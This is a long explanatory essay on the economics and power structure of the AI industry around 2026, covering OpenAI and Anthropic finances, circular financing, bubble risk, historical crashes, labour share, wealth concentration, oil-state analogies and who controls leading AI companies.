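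### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The AI companies' finances have been easier to judge since Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge of $72.4 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

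OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Forlini (2026) warns in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that such figures often rest on informal measures. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualised revenue combines current subscriptions with projected customer usage. The table also includes OpenAI's promised purchases (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*), Anthropic's promised purchases (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and Anthropic's latest revenue (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

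| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $50 billion a year in November | $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion a year |
| Free cash flow | About −$45 billion expected for 2026 | About +$3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Cash | About $130 billion | $122 billion before its share offering |
| Promised purchases of computing | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $630 billion |
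| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, with an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The total of about $81 billion was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week and were 45% above it by 4 December. Buyers got about 5% of the company and little say in it, because the founders keep a majority of the ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed existing shareholders to sell in the offering, so the company may not have received all of the $81 billion.

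### When a supplier pays its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, while Anthropic bought computing power from Amazon's data centres. Alphabet, which also sells Anthropic computing power, invested $10 billion in 2026. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, but argues that Amazon and Alphabet supplied much of the money Anthropic pays them, some of it indirectly, because their backing encouraged others to invest.

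In an invented example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. But the $10 billion it received was its own money, so in effect it has swapped chips that cost $3 billion for shares in the start-up. The shares may prove a good investment if the start-up finds customers, but if it fails, the chipmaker has to write off the $10 billion, which turns the $7 billion profit into a $3 billion loss.

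Such a deal is ordinary supplier credit if the customer wants the product anyway and can soon pay for it from sales, like a farmer who pays for a tractor after the harvest. The deal hides weak demand if the customer buys only because the supplier provides the money. The best test is whether the customer's own sales cover its purchases.

By that test, Anthropic's deals looked like ordinary credit in 2026. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $2.07, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion over the half-year. OpenAI is further from passing, since it expects to spend $45 billion more than it brings in during 2026. Even Anthropic's result is not conclusive, because some of its customers may be start-ups that depend on investors' money. Its five largest customers provided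 about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

Nvidia has financed more of its customers than any other supplier. In September 2025 it agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill the resulting data centres with Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025). In *Is there an AI bubble?*, a map of the industry's deals, Francis notes that press reports in July 2026 put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, but the guarantee the two companies signed in August was for $105 billion. Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier.

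Chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers use as security for loans. The US Federal Reserve described this practice in its November 2026 financial stability report, which 樊 summarises in *美联储重磅报告* (2026), and warned that the companies involved may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. These guarantees are especially risky because chips would lose their resale value if demand collapsed, so the chipmaker would have to pay out just as its own sales were falling.

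### How much the equipment has to earn

Equipment that costs $100 billion and lasts five years must earn $100 billion ÷ 5 = $20 billion a year to recover its price. That leaves nothing for electricity, staff or investors. If investors also want a yearly return r on the money still tied up, the equipment must earn

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where A is the yearly income after running costs, C is the purchase price and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. With a 10% return, the $20 billion becomes $26.4 billion. The table shows how much depends on the equipment's life.

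| Useful life | Yearly income to recover $100 billion | With a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | $40.2 billion |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $23.0 billion |
| 10 years | $10.0 billion | $16.3 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right for AI chips. A chip may run for ten years, but it can stop being worth running sooner because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Customers will still pay for old chips while computing power is scarce, though. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Assuming a life of six years instead of five reduces the yearly cost of $100 billion of equipment by $3.3 billion and raises reported profit by the same amount, without bringing in more cash.

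The same calculation gives a rough target for the industry. Tully says that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. If that holds for all of the $740 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and the buildings last 20 years, the companies would need to earn $118.4 billion a year to cover the equipment ($592 billion ÷ 5 years) and $7.4 billion a year to cover the buildings ($148 billion ÷ 20 years). That is about $126 billion a year before running costs or any return. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $117 billion a year.

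That comparison is too harsh in one way, because the four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But it covers only one year's spending, and if they spent $740 billion every year, the amount to recover would reach about $630 billion a year after five years. Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise to $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

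### Is it a bubble?

People who call the boom a bubble mean that investors are paying far more than future earnings can justify. Their best evidence from late 2026 is OpenAI. Its revenue grew by almost 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed flat through October and November, ending about 20% below the company's target. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Forlini cites, the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released only in mid-November, was at least part of the reason. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected to use up 80% more cash in 2026 than it had planned at the start of the year, and cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI's promised purchases, spread over four years, come to almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its revenue.

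The consulting firm Bain, as Francis reports, estimates that sustaining the build-out across the whole industry would take an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, which is more than 5% of current world output. Bain estimates that today's uses could provide only $1.2 to $1.8 trillion of that. The $6 trillion figure assumes that companies keep building at this pace, but they could stop well before 2031.

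Competition makes the target harder to reach. If Goldstein and Salib are right that competition between developers will pass most of the gains to customers, AI could be enormously useful and still earn little for the companies that paid for it.

The case that demand justifies the spending is also strong. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and 11,900 businesses were each paying it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. The independent analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, thinks Alphabet has plenty of customers and that its problem is paying for its expansion. Some of Google Cloud's growth comes from Anthropic, in which Alphabet invests, so the two companies'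 growth overlaps.

OpenAI's stall is better evidence of trouble at OpenAI than of trouble across the AI industry, because Anthropic and Google have been winning customers from it. But Anthropic also depends on continued growth. By the time it amended its prospectus, it had promised purchases of $895 billion, according to Francis, with about half due before the end of 2030. That half averages roughly $105 billion a year, more than one and a half times Anthropic's current revenue. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and two more quarters like that would take it well past $105 billion a year. If growth stopped as suddenly as OpenAI's did, however, Anthropic's sales would not cover the computing it has promised to buy, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel about 70% of the contracts in its October prospectus.

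According to the 2026 figures, demand for AI is growing fast, but the companies have committed to spending that only much greater demand can pay for. Whether this is a bubble depends on sales over the next few years.

### What railways and telecoms left behind

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds. During the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors paid a small deposit on each share and had to pay the rest whenever the railway called for it, much as cloud companies now owe rent on data centres that have not opened. Parliament approved many lines that competed for the same traffic. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and many of those who lost money were middle-class savers. The trains kept running, and larger railways took over many of the weaker ones.

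American railways became even more concentrated. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a failing company. J. P. Morgan and other bankers reorganised many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is closer to the present one because suppliers lent so much to their customers. Lucent, a telecom equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that bought its products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and another telecom company, IDT, bought its main assets for about $42 million. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which owned huge fibre-optic networks, failed in 2002. Their shareholders lost nearly everything, and their lenders lost a great deal. Verizon, one of the largest American telephone companies,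 later bought WorldCom's successor. But the glut of fibre also made it cheap to send data, which helped new companies such as YouTube.

The Federal Reserve's November report said that investment in data centres might soon outpace the telecom boom. It also noted that the large cloud companies had paid for much of the work from their own cash flow, at least until 2026, while the telecom start-ups had little income to fall back on.

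The assets left after a crash would also be different. Railway track and fibre can last for decades, so later owners had time to find uses for them. AI chips bought in 2026 might be worth little by the early 2030s. The buildings and their connections to the power grid would last longer, and their owners could install new chips.

### Who would bear the losses

Most workers with a pension already have money invested in the AI boom, because pension funds hold shares in the largest companies. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13% in a day after its October results, reducing its market value by more than $500 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Suppose a pension fund has 60% of its money in American shares, and a third of those are in companies that depend on AI. If the AI shares fell by half, the fund would lose 10% of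 its value (60% × ⅓ × ½). That would hurt people about to retire far more than those with decades to recover.

Losses on loans are harder to trace. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Some of the lending is private credit, in which investment funds instead of banks lend directly to companies. These funds raise money from pension funds and insurers, and also borrow from banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles and others involved in AI finance. This figure is the amount at stake rather than a forecast of losses, and much of it is probably owed by companies that could easily pay.

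Lisa Cook chairs the Federal Reserve's committee on financial stability. Treasury Today reports that she worries about off-balance-sheet financing and the many links through which unexpected losses could spread, though she does not consider private credit dangerous in itself. If a data centre's tenant stopped paying, the loss might pass from the developer to a private-credit fund, and then to an insurer that owes people retirement income.

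Financial professionals have become more nervous about AI. The share of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts who named it as a major risk to financial stability rose from 50% in May 2026 to 87% in November (赵, 2026, *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*). The survey is small, with 20 contacts in the spring (Federal Reserve, *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*), and the AI risks named in November included cyberattacks as well as share prices and debt. The November report also found that banks' capital, which absorbs their losses, was close to record levels. A crash might therefore be more like the one in 2000, when shareholders lost heavily, than the one in 2008, when major banks failed.

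### Whether AI companies are too big to fail

A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to save it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after criticism, and Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want such guarantees. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place.

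Sacks's argument is fairly convincing for a single AI developer. When a large bank fails, businesses may be unable to pay their staff, but if an AI developer failed, another company could buy and run its models, and its customers could switch to a competitor. The developer's suppliers would suffer more. OpenAI's suppliers are counting on income from its promise to buy about $750 billion of computing, and some have borrowed to build what it ordered. If OpenAI failed, the government might have to consider rescuing several companies and their lenders at once.

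A government that believes it is racing China would find it harder to refuse to rescue AI companies. Officials could present a rescue as national defence, even if it mainly benefited shareholders. Companies that expect to be rescued also have a reason to take bigger risks, because they keep the profits but bear only part of the losses.

The conditions of a rescue would determine who gained power from it. In 2009 the US government forced out the chief executive of General Motors, then took about 60% of the company in return for its help. It sold its last shares in 2013. A similar rescue of an AI company could require it to give the government voting shares, accept outside safety tests or provide computing power to universities. Loans without conditions would leave the owners as powerful as before while the public carried the risk. Strict conditions are also risky, because a president who controlled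 a leading AI company could use its models with little oversight. A rescue that merged several failed companies into one would concentrate computing power, much as the president's order does in *AI 2027*.

### Who would own AI after a crash

Smaller cloud companies that borrowed to buy chips would probably fail first. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the best known, fell 12% on 4 December 2026, when the news of OpenAI's flat revenue coincided with trouble at Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic would have more time. OpenAI's $130 billion in cash would last almost three years at its 2026 rate of spending, but much less if it had to make the purchases it has promised without new investors.

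Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the most likely buyers because they have large profits from other businesses. Alphabet could return to positive free cash flow by building less, although its $1 trillion of commitments limit how quickly it could cut back. Amazon and Alphabet already own large stakes in Anthropic. Business partners hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but a company in urgent need of money might have to offer them more control.

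Companies that bought the equipment cheaply could charge less than competitors who had paid full price, and drive some of them into bankruptcy too. If a buyer paid $30 billion for equipment that had cost $100 billion and had five years of use left, the equipment would need to earn $6 billion a year to recover the purchase price, compared with $20 billion a year at full price.

Newcomers could also benefit. If data centres stood half empty, their owners would rent out computing power for whatever they could get, and start-ups, universities and developers of open-weight models could afford far more of it. After the telecom crash, a few large companies ended up owning much of the fibre, while many small ones used it cheaply. The same could happen in AI, but the low prices would last only until the chips wore out or became too outdated. After that, newcomers would again depend on the companies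 that could afford new chips.

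## What people lose if their work is no longer needed

The companies and governments that control AI still depend on millions of other people. Workers can strike or move to a competitor, taxpayers fund the state, and soldiers and officials can refuse to help a government that goes too far. If AI could do all this work, ordinary people might keep all their legal rights but lose much of their ability to make anyone respect them.

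### Two versions of the argument

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that taxes work collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, so it pays for schools and courts. Technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because the engineers they need could work elsewhere.

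A government funded by oil gains little revenue from better schools. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, because their income resembles rent from a property. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies funded by AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way. They think AI would be worse, because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare, and because extracting it still requires workers.

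They also suggest checking for this by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and the businesses that use AI. In 2022, taxes on all company profits supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. If AI taxes reached shares like those of oil, governments would depend much less on people's wages.

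Some critics reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents without wages could not pay them and that the state would gain nothing by paying them. The claim about the state goes too far for a democracy, where parents can vote out a government that closes schools.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that even the owners of AI may end up with little control. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they cannot function without people.

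Companies that let AI make quick decisions would outcompete those that wait for human approval. As workers earned less, businesses would shift to serving whoever still had money. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. AI systems that write, recommend and hold conversations could keep spreading such beliefs however much harm the beliefs did. Governments could rely on AI for their tax revenue, replace soldiers and officials with it, and use it to draft laws too complex for citizens to follow.

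Each change makes the others harder to reverse. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying against taxes on AI, and then keep more of its profits. Even a sensible remedy, such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, can backfire, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes instead of on employers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, and a severe one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Either could happen without a conspiracy or an AI that disobeys its owner, because each company or government benefits from handing tasks to AI. But the severe outcome requires every attempt to fix the problem to fail for a long time while AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?*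 (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, since angry voters might tax or ban data centres long before AI ran the state.

### How machines change the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The rest goes to the owners of capital as profits, rent and interest. How adding machines affects this split depends on how easily they replace workers.

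Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment, and companies respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. When σ is constant,

capital income ÷ labour income = c × k^((σ − 1)/σ),

where k is the amount of capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose that workers and owners each start with half of all income, and that capital per worker then rises fourfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½ and the ratio rises from 1 to 4^½ = 2. Owners then get two-thirds of income and workers one-third. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to ¼ and workers get 80%.

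| σ | Capital income ÷ labour income | Labour share | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ¼ | 80% | +156% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | +100% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | +50% |
| Infinite | 4 | 20% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the technology and the number of workers stay the same. Workers' share and their wages can move in opposite directions. When σ is 2, the share falls by a third, but wages rise by half because the economy has more than doubled.

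In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why capital has not squeezed out workers in the past. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, extra hammers become less valuable and extra hands become more valuable. Albrecht (2026) reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labor, are well below 1.

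Full automation would push σ towards infinity, because a machine could take a worker's place in any task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, models such an economy. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the available compute, H is roughly the compute it would take to do people's work, and A is the output from each unit of compute. The labour share is H ÷ (Q + H). When Q is as large as H, workers get half of all income, but when Q is 99 times as large, they get 1%.

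Wages stay above zero in this model because each worker still saves the compute that would otherwise do the job. Restrepo proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, since workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. Some groups of workers could still lose a great deal. The proof fails if AI uses up land or energy that people need for their own work, which Kulveit and colleagues fear.

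People could earn as much as today and still have almost no economic leverage. When σ is 0.5, a strike by every worker would stop production. In Restrepo's model, with 99 times as much compute as human work, the same strike would reduce output by 1%.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this point may be far off, at least if AI needs as much computing as a brain. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI may need far fewer calculations than a brain to do a particular job, so these figures cannot be used to predict when the point will come.

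### Whether wealth would concentrate without limit

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more capital meant lower returns and higher wages, but will be right after full automation. Capital will then substitute easily for labor (σ well above 1), they argue, and will stay useful however much of it there is.

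The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, the income Gini would, by one estimate, be perhaps 0.95. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Homes, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, would gain little value from automation.

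Inequality would then keep growing if the rich continued to save more or earn more on their savings. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 8%, the ratio between them doubles about every 38 years. Large investors can also buy into promising companies before the public can. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary investors couldn't buy shares in Anthropic until its public offering in November 2026, by which time the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

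Albrecht agrees that AI could raise the share of income that goes to capital, perhaps to 70 or 80%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. Savers keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value plus a reward for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, it must earn at least 33% a year. For capital to grow without limit, the return must stay that high no matter how many machines already exist. He grants that robots could lower the required return by building other robots cheaply. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so unlimited concentration is possible but can't be confidently predicted.

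In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more basic objection that the forecast assumes people still control the AI and governments still protect private property, even when a few families own almost everything. He adds that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with most of it, rather than the heirs Piketty describes.

Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop the spiral, and they would tax large inheritances especially heavily. The tax would have to be close to global, because owners can invest elsewhere. Even if they cannot move existing machines, they can build all their new ones in a country with lower taxes. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after roughly a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take a year at most.

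Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the government takes half of all returns, machines must earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds those that would earn less. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less. A global agreement would not help, because savers can spend their money instead of investing it.

This objection applies mainly to the years before full automation. In the last row of the table above, wages do not depend on how much capital there is, so taxing capital would slow growth without lowering wages. A tax on consumption would avoid penalizing savers in either period, but Trammell and Patel point out that a flat one would still let ownership concentrate. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could support everyone in a rich enough economy. If output grew tenfold, for example, 5% of it would equal half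 of today's national income. He worries more about whether voters could still make anyone pay it.

### Pay and jobs so far

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share at the same time, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

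Another official measure of the labor share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, is higher but shows the same trend. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information, to 55.3% in early 2025 (Scheid, 2026) and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). About three-quarters of the fall since 2000 had happened by early 2025, but the share has since fallen roughly six times as fast.

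The labour share began to decline more than two decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain most of the fall. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Harry Holzer, a labour economist at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that workers' loss of political power was partly responsible. If he is right, political weakness can be a cause of a lower labour share as well as a result.

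The recent acceleration is more consistent with AI as a cause, but it also has other possible causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. He told Fortune (2026) that pay rose by 2.6% in the second quarter of 2026, but inflation driven by oil prices left workers no better off or slightly worse off. Scheid attributes part of the rise in productivity to AI.

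If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) shows that growth over the year to the third quarter was at the low end of its range for the past two years. Customers' spending on AI is also still small. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $117 billion a year, roughly 0.4% of American national income. Customers may save several dollars in wages for each dollar they spend, but even at five to one, the savings would equal about 2% of national income.

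AI investment can also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, separates changes within industries from the effect of activity moving between them. If most industries paid 70% of their income to workers, while data centres and chip companies paid 30%, moving a tenth of the economy from the first group to the second would lower the national labour share by 4 percentage points.

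Studies of particular occupations come closer to measuring replacement. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After allowing for changes that affected a whole company, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% after late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the losses were mostly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

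For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024 the average effect on either was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than a percent or two. The two findings are compatible, because companies can stop hiring beginners while average pay and hours barely change. Both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how replacement may begin than of how far it has gone.

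It is reasonable to think that AI has made it harder for some young people to find their first job. It may also have contributed to the latest fall in the labour share, but nobody has shown that it caused most of that fall.

### The comparison with oil states

Norway is the most encouraging oil state. It has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the good government Norway had before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

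Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, argues that if nothing limits leaders before resource money arrives, they have little reason to accept limits afterwards. By this reasoning, democracies should settle who controls AI income before it becomes large.

Norway is only a partial test, though. About 70% of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on people's work, so the state has never stopped depending on its citizens. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not what happens when the windfall replaces nearly all other revenue.

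Some autocratic oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

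Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. That weakens the claim that rulers look after people only when they need their work. But on their view, people's welfare depends on their ability to threaten the ruler, which Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove. People can also gain welfare without gaining power. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos's subjects became much healthier, but they could not vote him out, and he ruled until he died in 2020.

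Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is less convincing. Mining brings in about a third of the state's revenue, a similar share to oil's in Norway, but the $24 trillion of minerals they cite are still in the ground, and war explains much of the country's poverty. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds that resource-rich countries have grown more slowly on average, but considers the differences between them more interesting, such as Botswana doing well and Nigeria badly. Most studies find that oil harms democracy, but a sizeable minority find no effect, an effect only in some conditions, or a benefit. The comparison is therefore much better grounds for a warning about AI income than for a prediction.

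### New work, votes and ownership

People found new work after earlier waves of automation. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, yet most people still have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI may learn the tasks in new jobs as fast as people do.

Restrepo's model leaves people some work even then, in activities that the economy does not need in order to grow, perhaps crafts, live performance and hospitality. But the cost of the compute that could replace these workers limits their wages, and they could not shut down data centres by going on strike. New work is therefore a better answer to the fear of unemployment than to the fear of losing power. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that helps people do more instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel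 think it is hopeless to try to keep labour essential for ever, though even a delay would give voters time to write new rules while they still have leverage.

The right to vote could protect people who are no longer needed. Retired people neither work nor serve in the army, but politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that votes alone give people some power, though it is weaker for a society in which hardly anyone works, because today's pensioners have the support of workers who expect to grow old, and the state still needs those workers.

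Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because the government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also argue that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that a democracy could deliberately keep that ability widely spread. Mowshowitz reports Kulveit's reply that people's share of useful military strength would fall to zero along with their share of capital. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens may fall behind competing countries that do not.

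Spreading ownership would give people an income that does not depend on their work. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a dividend from compute or treating compute as a partly public resource, like land. Trammell and Patel would subsidise small inheritances, perhaps with a payment for every newborn, and make it easier for small investors to pool their savings. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recommends making AI available to everyone. But access alone may earn people little money, because those who can do the same work with the same model will undercut each other.

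A public fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. American workers receive roughly $15 trillion a year, about half of national income. Replacing that by spending 3% of a fund each year would take $500 trillion, about as much as all the world's households own. If automation raised returns to 15%, $100 trillion would be enough. A fund that bought AI shares early could also grow with the companies.

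The form of ownership matters as much as the amount. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor halved it, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. A government can cut a payment it decides on each year more easily than it can take back shares that people own themselves. But shares do not always bring control. If a public fund bought a third of Anthropic, it would be entitled to about a third of any dividends, but the founders could still outvote it.

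## Who controls the leading AI companies

Whoever chooses a company's directors controls it, because the directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. At several leading AI companies, one to seven founders choose some or all of the directors, although they own much less than half of the shares.

Founders who control a company while owning a minority of its shares usually do so through a special class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the rest carry one, the founder casts 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and casts about 61% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together cast slightly more than half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk had about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes in SpaceX before it took over xAI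 in February 2026.

| Company | Who can dismiss its head | Who holds the votes | Body meant to restrain the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Its board | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the other three seats | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
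| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | Page and Brin | Alphabet's board and internal safety councils |
| Meta | Its board | Zuckerberg | The same board |
| xAI | SpaceX's management and board | Musk | SpaceX's board |

The "five guys" of *The AI Doc* therefore have very different amounts of formal power. Demis Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace him. Zuckerberg and Musk choose the directors who supervise them. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose along with profit, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024.

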